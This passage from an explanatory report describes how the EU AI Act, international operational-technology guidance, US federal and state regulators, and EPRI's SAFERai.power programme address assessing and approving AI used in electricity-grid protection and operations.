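The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A machine-learning function that protects a power line could fall into this category, while a tool for forecasting demand normally would not. A Mondaq (2026) article on legal risks for power generators advises companies with European operations to check whether their systems qualify.

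The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the Act doesn't require independent approval comparable to a type test by an outside laboratory. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider defined and assessed in advance are exempt. This exemption resembles the change protocol in TR 5469.

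These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

International guidance is more specific about the grid's control equipment, but it isn't binding. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where the benefit justifies them, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a way of operating safely if it fails. They also advise against letting language models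 make safety decisions in these systems.

The United States has no comparable AI law for utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces NERC's mandatory reliability standards, but these don't specify what evidence would justify a learned protection function. According to Mondaq, it is also unsettled whether a utility faces the same penalty for a violation caused by an AI decision as for one caused by a person. A June 2026 executive order covers protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled threats and giving infrastructure operators AI tools for cyber defence, but it doesn't cover approving AI that operates equipment.

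State regulators have mostly been gathering information. Mondaq found that no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on operational AI by August 2026. Arizona was examining how utilities use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, with a workshop expected in October. New York's September order requires utilities to report what AI they use but doesn't specify how to test it.

### EPRI's SAFERai.power

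The US power industry is trying to write its own methods. In 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, launched SAFERai.power to assess AI before utilities use it in critical operations. According to T&D World, it plans three outputs:

- **A risk framework** will describe ways in which AI can fail, degrees of autonomy, safeguards and tiers of use.
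- **Evidence packages** will give suppliers and utilities templates for documenting the risks of a system.
- **An open-source toolkit** will support assessments whose depth depends on the use.

The founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, large utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, and the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA. With such broad membership, the group could agree on one set of questions for all utilities to ask and all suppliers to answer. But because its members include companies that sell AI, companies that want to use it and an organisation that sets reliability standards, people outside the group will need to scrutinise the thresholds for acceptance.

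SAFERai.power has so far announced its plans and members but no results. Its templates could improve safety cases if they require suppliers to report missed and false trips separately, state the operating envelope and identify the exact version tested. If they require only an overall accuracy figure and a description of the safeguards, they will add paperwork without giving utilities much more reason to trust a learned relay.
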